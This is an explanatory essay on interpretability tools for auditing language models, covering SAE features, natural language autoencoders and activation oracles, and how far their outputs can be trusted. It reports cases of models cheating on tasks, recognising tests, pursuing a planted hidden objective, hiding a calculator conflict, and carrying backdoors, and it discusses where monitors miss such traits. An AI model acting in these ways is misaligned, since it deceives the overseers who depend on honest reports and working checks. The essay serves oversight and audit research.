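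In another transcript, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and revealed the answer to its task. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the tool could detect cheating in this transcript. Inferring something from inactive features requires a control like this, although this one doesn't show that the features would have responded to a plan to cheat.

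OpenAI has also used features to find leads. Its researchers took 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses to the same prompts and picked the 100 SAE features whose estimated contributions differed most. Many of the top features were closest to tokens such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The researchers then measured separately whether the features caused the misaligned behavior.

### Translating activity into text

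A label describes what a unit responds to in general, while newer tools describe what a layer's activity contains at one token. The tool in the Mythos Preview audit was part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which resembles an SAE but uses English text in place of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that labeling is the slowest and least reliable stage of work with SAEs. An NLA has no separate labeling stage.

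An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives the layer's activity $h$, a long list of numbers, in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a description. The activation reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

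$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activity. The FVE is 0 if the estimates are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if they are perfect. Their NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method extends explain-and-simulate scoring from one unit to a whole layer, with the reconstructor as the simulator. Unlike simulation scoring, an NLA trains its two models together, so they could develop a private code that reconstructs the activity well but means nothing to a reader. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

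The verbalizer's descriptions may read like thoughts because of the examples it was trained on, so their style is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading only the text. Claude was instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

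Other tools are less open-ended but give a more specific answer or need less computation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an activation oracle as a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, such as what instructions that model received. It learns from cases where researchers know the answer. Oracles are useful when the auditor already has a question, but the question may lead the oracle to make a plausible guess. The Jacobian lens translates a layer's activity into likely tokens with a single linear calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls all such tools "readers" because they turn activity into text that a person or another model can check.

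### Which earlier tests carry over

With reconstruction, as with simulation scores, a description can predict numbers well and still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had been reading, because these are easy to verify, and found that a substantial share were false. One description of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific details. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the FVE, so a higher FVE doesn't make a given sentence more trustworthy.

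Repeating the measurement helps, since claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested oracles on models trained to encode a secret word that never appeared in their output. When an oracle answered in free text, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence, and five known words were enough to tune this estimate. If the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better. But agreement among answers can't reveal a mistake that an oracle makes every time.

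In an audit, the explanation-free baseline should be a model that reads only the transcript. Auditors should compare a description with this model's guesses to show that the description reveals something in the audited model's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on facts that the audited model could infer from the conversation, such as the user's occupation. They note that a language model given the whole conversation would probably score well too.

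Causal tests carry over in a new form. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$. They then changed the model's activity at that token to

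$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" at sufficient strength, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

A second experiment is more convincing because the edited words couldn't simply have carried over into the answer. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did.

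Nobody can observe a model's beliefs, so the researchers compared cases where they ought to differ. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of 50 descriptions, from randomly chosen tokens, indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test. Two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions qualified, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

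This is good evidence that the measure responds to something about tests, but it doesn't give the rate of evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic, the measure was positive on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. Some of the descriptions read "consistent with swebench task format", which might reflect only that the text looks like that benchmark. The measure also magnifies errors, because it counts a transcript as positive if any one of 50 descriptions is positive. If one description in a thousand were wrongly positive, and the errors were independent, about 5 percent of transcripts would be counted by mistake.

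For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe, a direction computed from the difference between prompts that mention a test and prompts that don't. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the judgments based on the verbalizer. The system card presents four transcripts that both methods flagged. The agreement makes those four more credible, but because they were selected for it, they can't show how often either method is right.

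### What readers can miss

NLAs improved the audit of the model with the planted objective. AI auditors without access to the training data found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they had an NLA. Without one, they found it in under 3 percent, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

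The same result shows why a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no such objective. Suppose an auditor thinks the model is as likely as not to have one, and a single attempt has a 13 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If the attempt finds nothing, the probability falls only from 50 to about 47 percent. If attempts were independent, the auditor would need 22 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding an existing objective at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because they use the same NLA and share its blind spots.

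The results depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Explanations from an NLA trained on activity from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Explanations from one trained on activity two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward-model bias, so someone who had only that NLA would have missed the motive.

A reader may also be unable to express a concept that is present in a model's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the concept's presence and an oracle's ability to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A model might be unable to describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it.

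Compute also limits how much of a transcript an NLA can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it reads, so the researchers consider it impractical to read more than about 10,000 tokens. If a response has 5,000 tokens and the relevant activity occurs on 20, a random sample of 50 tokens has only an 18 percent chance of including one of them. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was positive less often than the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. Better sampling might not have been enough, since descriptions at neighboring tokens didn't mention a test either.

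### Where developers stand

Developers have become more interested in using these tools and less confident that they can fully explain a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

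One reason for the shift is that the alternatives may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less by reading what a model writes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

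Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly.

Labels on individual neurons have also regained support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire, argues that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely after all. Nick Cammarata, one of its five authors, also worked on OpenAI's 2023 project. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it.

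Neuron labels have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using automated descriptions, the texts that activate them most and a Jacobian lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received additional training. Auditors should therefore usually train a classifier if they have labeled examples, and rely on neuron labels if they don't.

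### Leads and confirmation

The case for using labels and readers now is that they provide leads people can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. The investigation could have succeeded even if many details in the descriptions were wrong.

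They can also support a conclusion from another method. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, then showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

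Methods confirm each other's findings most strongly when they have different weaknesses. NLA descriptions and SAE features both depend on the model's activity, and a related language model may write or judge the text for both. The faulty training examples behind the language switching provided stronger confirmation because the researchers could inspect them without either tool.

Auditors have the most reason not to rely on these tools when they find nothing. Further testing usually exposes a false lead, but an auditor who finds nothing may not test further. A developer who releases a model because no unit has a worrying label is relying on the labels' coverage of the model, which nobody has measured.

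### What an auditor should ask for

| Use of the labels or descriptions | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | How many of a sample of leads proved correct, and whether a keyword search or a plain reading of the transcripts would have found them for less |
| Supporting a finding that a trait is present | Accuracy on new texts like those in the audit, including near misses such as fiction and honest mistakes; a stability check; the margin over explanation-free baselines; the effect of changing the unit at several strengths in the audited version of the model, compared with random directions; confirmation by a method with different weaknesses |
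| Supporting a finding that a trait is absent | The accuracy checks above for the search as a whole; how often the same search finds traits that researchers have planted; which layers, tokens and kinds of text it covered; a case in the same model where the tool did respond to the trait |

Planted traits give the most direct measure of coverage, but auditors need many of them. If a search finds all 10 planted traits, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is at least 95 percent, the search would have to find 59 out of 59 planted traits. Planted traits may also be easier to find than traits that arise by accident, particularly if researchers planted them by training the model on documents that describe them.
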